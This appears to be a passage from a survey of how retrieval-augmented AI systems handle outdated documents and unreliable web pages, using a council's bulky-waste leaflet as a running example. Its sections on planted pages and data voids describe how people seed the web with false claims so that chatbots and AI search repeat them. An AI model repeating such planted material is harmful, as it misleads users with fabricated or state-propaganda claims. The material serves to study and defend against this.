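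In a corpus with documents from 2006 to 2026, an old leaflet from 2021 has a similarity of 0.82 to the question, and the new one from 2026 has 0.80. On similarity alone, the old leaflet ranks first. With the formula, it scores 0.41 + 0.375 = 0.785, and the new one scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. But if somebody scans the old leaflet again and the system records its year as 2026, it scores 0.91 and ranks first again.

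The test collection had one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the reranker reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rate was still between 53% and 61%. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, the benefit mostly disappeared, and in one case the rate rose slightly. With wrong dates, the reranker never chose the current document in any subject, which was worse than plain similarity search.

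The formula also favors newer documents when nothing has changed, so a 2012 rule that is still in force loses points relative to a recent page that only mentions the subject. For a corpus that mixes settled and fast-changing material, an editor's time seems better spent recording when each document stops applying than adjusting the weights.

### Linking the versions of a document

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) handles documents that exist in numbered or dated versions, such as software manuals and laws. The paper gives the example of a component in the programming library PyTorch that gained a new setting in version 2.1. When asked about that setting in version 2.0, an ordinary RAG system retrieves the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5, because those pages discuss it and the 2.0 page doesn't, and then answers wrongly.

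Their system builds a graph in which every document links to its versions in order, and every version links to its own passages. A language model identifies the document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only that version's passages. Versions must be ordered by number rather than by date, because two can come out on the same day, as Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 did.

When it builds the index, the system also compares consecutive versions and saves a note of each change, which it can retrieve like any other passage. If a resident asks when the sofa price went up, the system needs these notes because each leaflet gives only its own price.

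The first version of the paper reported 90% accuracy against 58% for ordinary RAG, and Xu quotes those figures. In November 2026 the team replaced that test with two larger ones. On 869 questions about software documentation, VersionRAG got 84.2% to 94.4% right, depending on the model, and ordinary RAG got 34.3% to 57.6%. On 547 questions about five amended UK statutes, VersionRAG got 67.6% to 74.8% right and ordinary RAG got 20.7% to 26.0%.

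Most of that gain doesn't need a graph. With GPT-5.4 mini on the software questions, ordinary RAG reached 40.5% and the full system 94.4%. A plain filter that matched each passage's document and version labels to the question reached 85.5%, and any vector database that can store a label with each passage can do this. The saved changes accounted for most of the rest. Without them, accuracy on questions about changes that no document mentions fell by 28 points on average.

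The team that built the system also designed the test, and a language model wrote the questions, although an audit of 120 reference answers found only 2 wrong. A more important limit for a public service is that many of the questions depend on a particular version. Residents don't ask about "leaflet version 4", so the council's system would have to default to the latest one. It could do that only if someone had uploaded the new leaflet and the system had recognised that it replaced the old one.

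### Giving each fact its own dates

The facts in one leaflet can expire at different times. *NuggetIndex*, by Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), therefore splits documents into individual facts and keeps a record of each. The record holds the fact itself (bulky waste collection, price, £20), a validity interval, links to the sentences that support it, and a status (active, deprecated or contested). When a question arrives, the system discards deprecated facts and those whose interval doesn't include the relevant date before ranking the rest.

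A language model extracts the facts, but fixed rules assign the dates. A fact's interval starts on a date given in the text, such as "since 2019", or else on the date of the document. It ends on a date given in the text, or else stays open. When a new fact has the same subject and attribute as a stored one but a different value, the system checks whether the attribute can have only one value at a time. A company can have many board members, so a new name doesn't contradict the stored ones. A price normally has one value, so if one fact starts later and at least two sources support it, the system ends the older fact's interval where the newer one begins. Otherwise it marks both as contested and can tell the answering model that sources disagree.

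The two-source rule protects against a single bad page, but it fits a curated corpus poorly. The council's own price list is enough to establish the price, yet under this rule the new £35 and the old £20 would both count as contested until a second document repeated the new price. An editor would want to exempt documents from the body that sets the price or policy.

On questions built from Wikipedia's revision history, 93.1% of the facts the system used were valid at the date in question, compared with 84.0% for ordinary passage retrieval. The share of answers containing inconsistent facts fell from 16.1% to 7.2%. But recall, the share of the needed facts that appeared in the top 20 results, also fell, from 49.7% to 34.3%. Zerhoudi and colleagues present this recall as a success because a cruder filter on document dates reduced it to 0.2%, but the drop still matters to a user whose question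 now goes unanswered. When they switched off the validity filter, most of the lost recall came back, but so did the errors.

The system is weakest at finding the dates on which facts ended, the step that matters most for stale entries. It found only two thirds of these dates, because texts often don't mention an end. When it did find one, it was right 95.5% of the time. A fact whose end date it misses stays active until a newer fact contradicts it.

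Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, found a similar benefit from storing facts by subject, attribute and date, though the benefit was smaller for a larger model. On questions about past years that Llama 3 8B got wrong unaided, it answered 83% correctly when given these records and 63% when given passages from the latest Wikipedia page. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 81% and 77%.

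Recording when a fact expired doesn't help if the search doesn't use that information, and at least one product has this problem. In a test by Murshed, Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as expired, but its default search returned them anyway. It ranked the current version first for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, the figure rose to 83.3%.

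### Checking for conflicts when a document arrives

Editors can also catch a contradiction as it enters the collection, when a person is already looking at the new document. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes such a check for PDF files. For each new passage, the system fetches up to 30 similar passages from other files. This search only has to find passages on the same subject, because a language model, GPT-4o mini, then reads each pair and judges whether they contradict each other.

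If the system finds a conflict, it holds the new passage back and shows an editor both texts with the model's reasoning. The editor can keep the old passage, keep the new one, keep both with a tag, or write a replacement, and the system logs the decision. This suits a curated corpus because the choice stays with someone who knows which document has authority.

In the test, 95.1% of the pairs the model flagged were real conflicts, and it found 78.7% of the conflicts it examined. Of the 173 items for the editor to review, 7 were false alarms. The misses are especially worrying because they were typically pairs that differed only in one name or number, as an old and a new price list do. The model identified the difference but classed it as unimportant. For short factual entries, a simple program that compares figures and dates could back up the model.

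The check did worse on real contradictions between Wikipedia articles by different people. It would have caught only about 60% of them, partly because the two texts were sometimes too dissimilar for the system to compare.

With the check, the altered passage reached the answering model for 18% of the questions it could affect, down from 85%. Accuracy on those questions rose by 2.5 or 5.5 points, depending on how the system ranked passages, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers had created the contradictions by swapping in another name of the same type, and the results were often implausible enough for the model to reject. An outdated price is plausible, so the benefit might be larger in practice. It might also be smaller, because the test used a simulated editor that resolved every conflict correctly, and real editors will make mistakes.

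### A refresh loop

None of these methods would have helped the Icelandic archive, because they all need the newer information to arrive first, and in a neglected collection it doesn't. Live web search could supply it if the results were used to flag entries for editors to check, rather than to answer the user directly. There seems to be no published test of this whole process, so what follows is a design, with evidence for some of its parts.

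1. Each entry carries the address of its official source, the date when an editor last checked it, and a date for the next check. Prices might come up every month and telephone numbers once a year.
2. On that date, a program turns the entry into a direct question, such as "What does the council charge now to collect a sofa?", and searches the web, starting with the official source.
3. A model compares the result with the entry. If they agree, the program records the check. If they differ, it puts both texts and their addresses in an editor's queue.
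4. The editor decides. If the change is real, the editor enters an end date for the old entry and adds the new text. The old entry stays in the collection to answer questions about the past.

A resident's question can also trigger a check when a live search for it turns up something that contradicts an entry. The editor's approval keeps the corpus curated. If search results were added without it, one misleading page could become a permanent part of the trusted collection.

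Step 2 uses a direct question because models often don't look for changes unless asked. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and reported the closure when asked whether the museum would be open, but it recommended the museum without checking when asked for an itinerary in Normandy.

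They tested eight models in this way on deaths of public figures and on people leaving official posts, all after the models' training data ended. With a direct question and high reasoning effort, nearly every configuration found at least 96.5% of the deaths. When the question depended on the change without asking about it, as when a user asks for experts to invite to write a foreword, accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower with the models' own search tools. For people who had left office, the drop was 15 points. In more than half of the failures, the model never searched for the fact that had changed. A system that relies on its model to notice stale corpus entries while answering would probably miss changes in the same way.

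A council's prices will be harder to check than the death of a celebrity, which dozens of news sites report. The test also covered only facts that had changed, so it doesn't show how often a model would wrongly report a change, which may matter more to the editor than how many changes it finds. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 entries, 50 of them overtaken since the last check. A search that finds 96% of the changes puts 48 real cases in the queue. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 950, it adds about 48 false ones, so about half of the flags are false. With false alarms on 20%, about four out of five flags would be false, and editors would soon stop reading them.

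*NuggetIndex* includes a smaller version of the idea. If the newest source in the collection is more than a year old and the system has no active fact for a question, it can run one web search and store the results under a separate label, so that later steps can require a second source before accepting them. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this option but report no test of it. Because the search runs only when no active fact exists, it would miss a stale price that the system still lists as active.

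The closest thing to a working refresh loop is Apple's *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025), which has run in production since May 2025. It updates a knowledge graph, a large database of facts such as people's heights and cities' populations. When someone edits a Wikipedia page, the system extracts the facts about the page's subject again in case they have changed. A second language model then checks that the page supports them, and a ranking step chooses between competing values. For important subjects, most updates take under two hours. New facts reach the database about 50 days earlier than under Apple's older process.

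A team audits a random sample of about 2,000 facts each week, and the system may keep running only if at least 95% are correct, a standard it has met since launch. Sampling suits millions of facts about height and population. A council or a hospital has fewer entries and more at stake in each one, so an editor can approve every change. It can also copy the trigger by watching the official price page for edits, which uses fewer resources than searching the web on a schedule and raises fewer false alarms, as long as the council keeps that page up to date. The audits measure whether the facts that Apple adds are correct, but not how many old facts in the database are now wrong because the page that would have corrected them never changed.

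## What is wrong with the pages web search returns

A refresh loop helps only if live search finds something better than the entry being checked. Some of the pages that search returns come from weak or partisan outlets, and others are opinion pieces or second-hand reports of a document the system could have opened itself. Language models wrote a sizeable share of the pages. Some are old or undated, and a few were published only so that AI systems would repeat them.

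### Weak outlets, opinion and second-hand reports

Reviewers in the Icelandic study flagged a source in 35% of web answers, most often for partisanship, opinion or second-hand reporting. A larger audit, *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses outside Icelandic politics. It put 100 questions to 12 systems: eight language models with search, Google's ordinary results, and three search tools sold to AI developers. The questions covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, forum-style queries and puzzles that combine several facts. A language model then scored 3,996 cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, three for the content (relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality) and five for the page (freshness, author, owner, the site's reputation, layout).

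| System | Factual accuracy | Neutrality | Freshness | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.77 | 4.55 | 4.49 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.45 | 81.3 |
| Google, top five results | 4.22 | 3.78 | 4.06 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.13 | 3.85 | 4.74 | 79.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4.08 | 3.62 | 4.36 | 78.5 |
| Tavily | 4.07 | 3.80 | 4.45 | 78.3 |

On the neutrality scale, 4 means balanced professional journalism and 3 means an opinion piece grounded in fact. Ten of the 12 systems averaged below 4, so opinionated pages must have been fairly common among their citations. On factual accuracy, a page scored 5 only if it supported its claims with primary sources, such as official documents or research. Pages that relied on news reports scored 4, and most systems averaged close to that.

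Even a second-hand report that was accurate when written goes out of date if the original figure changes. Several reports can also copy one press release and look like independent confirmation. Two such copies would satisfy the two-source rule that Zerhoudi and colleagues use to decide when a new fact replaces an old one.

The quality of sources depended on both the search tool and the model. With the search tool Tavily, a DeepSeek model scored 70.1 overall without step-by-step reasoning and 75.8 with it. In one shopping query, the reasoning model searched again because the first results covered only part of the request. With Gensee, the model without reasoning scored 76.0, and reasoning did not improve the score.

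One of the researchers works for Gensee, which came third of the 12. The team also tested the automatic grader on only 45 pages, labelled by two graduate students, and used the same pages to tune it. The models are now about a year old, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that the systems differ.

A single neutrality score also doesn't separate a source's type from its editorial independence. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, sorts each cited source into one of six types, from primary to informal, and separately flags outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. Its rules flag the Chinese news agency Xinhua, but not government websites that publish official records or the BBC, which is editorially independent though publicly funded.

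### Are the cited pages worse than ordinary search results?

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its results page, cite web pages as sources. Two large studies compared these pages with the ordinary results for the same queries and reached opposite conclusions.

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries over 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results. The AI results cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than traditional search did, based on credibility ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

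Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, issued 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 returned an Overview. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. The websites cited in the Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the same first pages of results.

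Much of the gap comes from social media. Platforms with little editorial control, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, supplied 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the Overviews' citations. Most people don't read a whole page of results, however, so the team also compared the citations with only the top few links:

| Ordinary links compared | Sites cited by the Overview | Ordinary links |
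|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

On average, the first link leads to a slightly more credible site than those the Overview cites. The Overview's sources are more credible only when compared with results lower on the page.

The dates and the queries are likelier reasons for the disagreement between the two studies than the choice of ratings. Google may have improved its selection by spring 2026, and trending queries are an unusual sample, since just over half of them were about sport. The choice of ratings probably isn't the reason, because the Overviews still came out ahead when Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although another measure showed no significant difference. The ratings covered only 60% of the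 cited links and 49% of the first-page links. Most of the scores are for whole websites, so they don't separate news reports from opinion columns.

ChatGPT also mostly cites reputable publishers when it answers health questions. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, entered 100 common health questions into ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on 11 January 2026, asked for sources each time, and examined the 615 pages it cited. Established institutions, such as hospitals, government bodies, journals and Wikipedia, published 75.7% of them.

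The pages offered little that a reader could check. Of these pages, 64.7% named no author, and only 7.0% named an author with credentials. Most (60.8%) listed no references, and 70.4% had no statement that a medical professional had reviewed them. These signals don't track reputation closely. Review statements appeared on 71.1% of pages from commercial health sites and 13.4% of government pages, yet few people would trust the government pages less for it. A program that looked only for bylines and review statements would underrate many pages whose authority comes from the institution behind them.

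### Pages written by language models

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search cites AI-written text. They took 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment from collections of real user queries, leaving out questions about countries other than the US, and entered them into the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

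Pangram classed 3,056 of those pages, about 16%, as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Among topics, it was highest for health.

The true share could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. The researchers also left out pages it classed only as possibly AI-written, and could not check videos, images or PDF files.

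A machine-written page isn't necessarily bad. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were medical research papers in a US government archive, and their authors may have used a model to polish their English. The audit didn't check whether the pages were accurate. The researchers also searched 200 of the pages for a statement that AI had helped write them and found none.

Blocking a few websites would remove little of this material because the machine-written pages are scattered across many sites. The 25 most cited websites held only 2.9% of them. Of the websites checked, 28% had at least one such page, and two thirds of those had only one. The 35 websites with the most machine-written pages held about a quarter of the total. One of them, with 28 such pages, calls itself an AI-powered research tool. When a search returns a page like that, the model uses another model's answer as evidence and is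 a step further from the original sources.

The sources a web page cites may also be poor. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, went online in October 2025. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of its articles, about 884,000, with the matching ones in English Wikipedia. On Grokipedia, 5.5% of articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% on Wikipedia. Among articles without a notice saying that the text came from Wikipedia, the figures were 11.7% for Grokipedia and 0.9% for Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time for a company in the Wikimedia group, but the difference also appears with reliability ratings from outside Wikipedia. The study covers Grokipedia's first days and doesn't measure how often AI search cites it, but it shows how a weak source can reach a model through a page that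 looks like an ordinary encyclopedia entry.

### Old pages, undated pages and stored copies

Live search retrieves the current version of a page, but that version may be years old. Jacques and colleagues found that 40.7% of the health pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were either dated before 2020 or undated. Another 22.9% were from 2020 to 2023, and 36.4% were from 2024 or later. Because the study counted old and undated pages together, the number of pages from before 2020 is unknown. An undated page may have been revised recently, but neither the user nor the model has a date to check.

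Of the cited pages from the websites of individual practices and professionals, 61.6% were from 2024 or later, compared with 50.4% for government bodies, 41.0% for medical institutions and 2.9% for peer-reviewed journals. A system that simply preferred recent pages would therefore favour the group with the least institutional oversight. A recent page on a clinic's website may exist mainly to attract patients.

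Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a page's freshness and any of their other scores, which suggests a builder can't use a site's reputation to guess whether a page is up to date. But their grader was least accurate on freshness, with an average error of 0.91 points compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the other seven scores, and random errors of that size would hide a real correlation.

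Dating a web page is harder than it looks, because one page can carry several dates. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares AI answer services with Google on questions about electronics and cars, describes a typical procedure. A program looks for a date in the page's hidden metadata and then in its visible text. If it finds several, it prefers the date of publication to the date of the last change. It marks the page as undated if it finds none. The freshness of n dated pages is then

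F = (1/n) · Σ 1 / (1 + age in days)

and the study multiplies F by coverage, which penalizes services whose pages often lack a date.

A page from yesterday contributes 1/2 to the sum, and one from a year ago contributes 1/366. A service that cites one page from yesterday and four from a year ago therefore scores about 0.10, while a service that cites five pages from a month ago scores about 0.03, even though four of the first service's pages are much older. The method also prefers publication dates, so if the council put its price page online in 2015 and corrected the price last week, the page would be treated as more than ten years old.

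The model may also receive an outdated copy of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites and observed how AI search services used them between September and November 2026. They hid several unguessable codes in each page and asked a service about one code, then later about another. If the service got the second code right and no new request reached the website, it must have used a stored copy.

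The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered from stored copies of web pages, even when a different user's question had caused the page to be fetched. They largely ignored websites' settings for how long a copy may be reused. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and they did not show the copy's age. The services also stored failed fetches, so a page that was briefly offline could stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it.

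Some current information never reached the models. No service read text that appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. If the council's site shows the price of a sofa collection in an interactive calculator, the model may receive only the price typed out in the forum post.

The model may never open the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. The models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, and this was associated with more outdated answers and more citations that did not support the claim. Making the system open the official page before it answers can fix some of this.

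### Planted pages

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, claimed an achievement in a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place, posting the claim on a personal website to see whether AI systems would repeat it. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google and OpenAI replied that they knew of the problem and were working on it.

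This was one person's demonstration on a silly subject, and another journalist failed to take over the title with a rival claim. Germain attributes the failure to other pages, including the BBC's own report, having mentioned the first claim by then. But Germain also found companies influencing AI answers about medical products and personal finance, where a false claim can do harm. Ordinary search results have the same weakness, but there a reader can see that the person making the claim is also the person it flatters, which an AI summary can leave out.

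Governments have similar motives. In March 2025, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. It saw this as evidence of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in models' training data or in the search results that chatbots read.

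### Data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted both the figure and the explanation. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

Their alternative explanation is the data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists online. A search engine still returns whatever weak pages it can find on such a subject. On this view, the chatbots cited Pravda sites because nobody else had written about those stories.

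To compare the explanations, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each question in English from Britain and Switzerland, in four separate sessions per chatbot and country, which gave 416 answers. Three questions were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and five used narrow details that had appeared only in Pravda stories. If flooding the web worked in general, Pravda links should have turned up for all three kinds of question.

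Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, all in response to the ten narrow questions. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims did. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and only four of those used a Pravda link to do so. But about a third of the other answers that cited a Pravda site presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credibility than it deserves.

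The result is good evidence that the network had not distorted chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a campaign could target data voids or create them. Someone who invents a story about a nonexistent laboratory, for example, also writes the only pages about it. Germain's contest was a void of this kind. Alyukov and colleagues consider targeting unlikely in this case, since the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. The website Riddle seems right to argue that their findings and NewsGuard's are compatible, because disinformation does best on obscure subjects until they attract attention. The 5% and 33% figures come from different questions and counting methods, and neither is an estimate of what ordinary users see.

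Another investigation found more citations of this kind. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, examines chatbots that cite Russian state media. According to the Odessa Journal, in what appears to be the same study, researchers put 300 questions to chatbots in five languages, and about 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones, and it was higher where reliable information was scarce. The count includes all state-linked media, not only the Pravda network, and such citations aren't always a fault, since an answer about the Russian government's position might reasonably cite a Russian state outlet.

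The difference between poisoning and data voids affects how much filtering a combined system needs. If planted pages could outweigh good ones on any subject, web search would need heavy filtering for every question. If they mostly get through where good pages are missing, the builder can concentrate on recognizing those subjects and adding reliable documents about them to the curated corpus. Some search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void, but they do so inconsistently, and little is known about whether the chatbots connected to them receive the warning.

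### Why small languages and fresh events are most exposed

Planted pages can make up a larger share of what a model reads when a subject has few good pages. Suppose a system reads the top ten results for a question and three planted pages exist on the subject. If there are also hundreds of good pages, a search engine that gives any weight to reputation will probably fill all ten places with good ones. If there are only two good pages, all five reach the model, and the planted ones are in the majority.

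The second situation is common in small languages, where each good source that the search misses is a large part of what exists. Missing the public broadcaster, as the Icelandic system did, therefore matters more than it would in English. Bad pages cost about the same to produce in any language, since a network that machine-translates its articles can add another language cheaply, but honest reporting still needs people who speak the language and know the place.

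Few direct measurements support this reasoning. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions only in English, and so did Allaham and Diakopoulos, who also left out questions about other countries. The five languages in the Odessa Journal's report are all large European ones. Credibility ratings probably cover a smaller share of links in small languages, since even for US queries they covered only about half of the first-page links. A low rate of bad sources in an English audit is therefore weak evidence that a service in Icelandic would have a low rate too.

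A new event creates a temporary data void in every language. In the first hours there may be rumours and guesses but no official statement. Once a statement is published, it may take another day or more to appear in answers if the service reuses a stored copy of the page. Google says it holds back AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics. But on 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II moon launch, 32.1% of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues issued returned an AI Overview, compared with 13.7% over the whole study period.

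Answers about developing events are also harder to check. When the same team compared the Overviews' claims with the pages they cited, 48% of the claims in the climate category matched, compared with 89% overall. Most of the climate queries were about the weather, and the forecasts had changed before the team captured the pages. An editor who checks a citation hours later could have the same problem.

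Suppose the council's refuse collectors go on strike this morning and a resident asks whether the crew will still come for the sofa. The corpus has a leaflet that lists Tuesday as collection day, which was correct until the strike. The council hasn't yet updated its website, and the only page about the strike is a forum post that may be wrong about which depots are involved. Neither source can settle the question, so the best the system can do is give the resident the council's telephone number.

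## Searching the web only when the corpus falls short

Most questions to a council don't depend on the day's news. When a leaflet already contains the answer, a web search adds delay, cost and the risk of using a weak page. Some agents query the corpus and the web every time, but a cheaper design answers from the corpus by default and searches the web only when the corpus falls short. This design needs a trigger, which is a test for when to search. Searching too rarely leaves users with gaps and outdated answers, while searching too often replaces vetted documents with unvetted pages.

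### How Corrective RAG decides

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed the best-known design of this kind. They put a small model, the evaluator, between the search and the model that writes the answer. The search returns about ten documents for each question. The evaluator reads the question together with each document and gives that document a relevance score between −1 and 1. Two thresholds then turn the scores into one of three actions:

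- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the corpus documents and refines them (the "Correct" action).
- If every document scores below the lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web ("Incorrect").
- In every other case, the system refines the corpus documents, searches the web as well, and uses both ("Ambiguous").

The system refines each document by cutting it into strips of a few sentences. The evaluator scores every strip, and the system drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the best. For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to at most three keywords. Google then returns five results, with Wikipedia pages preferred, and the evaluator picks out the relevant paragraphs.

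In the council's system, a question about the price of sofa collection might bring up a leaflet that scores 0.8. The system would keep the strip with the price and drop the one about garden waste. For a question about carrying the sofa down from the third floor, the same leaflet might score 0.1, so the system would add web results. If a resident asked who won last night's football match, every leaflet would score close to −1, so the system would use only the web.

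Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by trial for each test. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people, places and works, they used 0.59 and −0.99. The lowest possible score is −1, so the system stopped using the corpus only when all ten documents scored close to that. For writing biographies, they raised the upper threshold to 0.95. Anyone using a different corpus would have to find new values.

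The evaluator has 0.77 billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run. On PopQA, it correctly classified whether the search had succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt.

### What did the work in the 2024 results

Yan and colleagues ran many variants on the same 1,399 PopQA questions, so their results show which parts mattered. They generated the answers with Meta's ordinary Llama 2 7B and with a version that other researchers had trained to work with retrieved text.

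| Set-up | Ordinary Llama 2 | Retrieval-trained Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, corpus only | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Plain RAG, web results added to every question | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Refined corpus documents, no web | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Refined corpus documents and web for every question | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Web only, for every question | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Full method | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Full method without refining the documents | 49.8% | 54.2% |
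| Full method without the web-only action | 54.4% | 59.5% |

Adding web results to every question raised plain RAG's accuracy by only 1.7 points with the ordinary model. Removing refinement from the full method lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points, to slightly below plain RAG, while removing the web-only action lowered it by 0.5 points, or about seven questions.

That last figure understates the web's contribution, because questions in that variant still got web results alongside the corpus documents. A better comparison is between the full method and refined documents without web results, which the full method beat by 2.5 points with the ordinary model and 3.1 with the other. Choosing sources for each question also beat always using both, by 2.2 and 1.8 points. These gains are modest, and the models are now very old. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, which would reduce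 the benefit of refinement.

PopQA is also an odd test of web search. Each question concerns a subject with its own Wikipedia page, and the web step prioritized Wikipedia. Most of the answers, such as someone's birthplace, never change. The results show that a second search can find a page the first one missed, but provide little evidence about whether the web can supply newer information.

### The 2026 reproduction

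In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components. The rebuilt system kept the same evaluator, used Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to write the answers, and searched Wikipedia instead of Google. On 1,385 PopQA questions, plain RAG with one document got 51.4% right. The corrective system got 54.4% right without outside search and 53.2% with the Wikipedia search.

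The step that gives the method its name made the result slightly worse, but the difference is about 17 questions in a single run and could be chance. The overall score also doesn't match the breakdown. Yalavarthi reports that Wikipedia raised accuracy on the 379 "Ambiguous" questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, which should have increased the overall score by about a point. Either the system did worse on the other questions in that run, or one of the figures is wrong.

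The more useful part of the paper is Yalavarthi's analysis of how much each word raised or lowered the evaluator's score, which found that the evaluator mostly matches names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered the score of a text about cell biology. The analysis covers only nine examples, but it fits how Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator. They counted a passage as relevant if it came from the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in the question.

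Matching names works poorly when a question contains no names. The evaluator put 88.3% of a set of school science questions in the "Ambiguous" group. A council's or hospital's system would have the same problem with questions like "Can I put paint in the brown bin?" and would search the web for nearly all of them.

Names can also make the evaluator too confident. It was usually confident about PopQA's 40 questions on people's religion, but the system got only two right. The retrieved passages were probably about the right person but didn't mention religion.

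### Relevant but out of date

The old sofa leaflet passes this kind of test because it mentions the council, the sofa and the charge. It gets a high score, so the system doesn't search the web. Yan and colleagues describe the evaluator as assessing "relevance and reliability", but its training labels cover only relevance. A better relevance model would also accept the leaflet, because the leaflet is relevant.

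This failure is worse than leaving a question unanswered. Ahmed and colleagues found that an outdated document can overturn an answer that the model would have got right unaided. Refinement may add to the problem. If a line at the bottom of the leaflet says that charges apply until 31 March 2026, a relevance filter could drop it because it doesn't mention sofas, even though it is the only text that shows the price has expired.

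Checking the draft answer instead of the documents doesn't solve this. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system for a scientific facility that checks its draft answers. It searches again with a reworded query when less than half of the retrieved evidence counts as supported or when at least three named items remain unverified. This should catch made-up answers, but the old leaflet fully supports the answer "£20", so the system wouldn't search again.

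### A threshold with live data behind it

The Comprehensive RAG benchmark (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is better suited to studying the effect of age, because it sorts its questions by how fast their answers change. *CRAG*, which shares its acronym with Corrective RAG, contains 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general subjects. The answers to 10% of them, such as share prices, change within seconds. Another 13% change up to once a day, 23% up to once a year, and 54% never change.

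For each question, Yang and colleagues stored up to 50 web pages, which they collected at the time they asked it. They also built 38 simulated data services that answer requests using a stored database of 2.6 million people, companies and other entities. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. This scoring suits a public service, where giving a wrong price is worse than giving no price.

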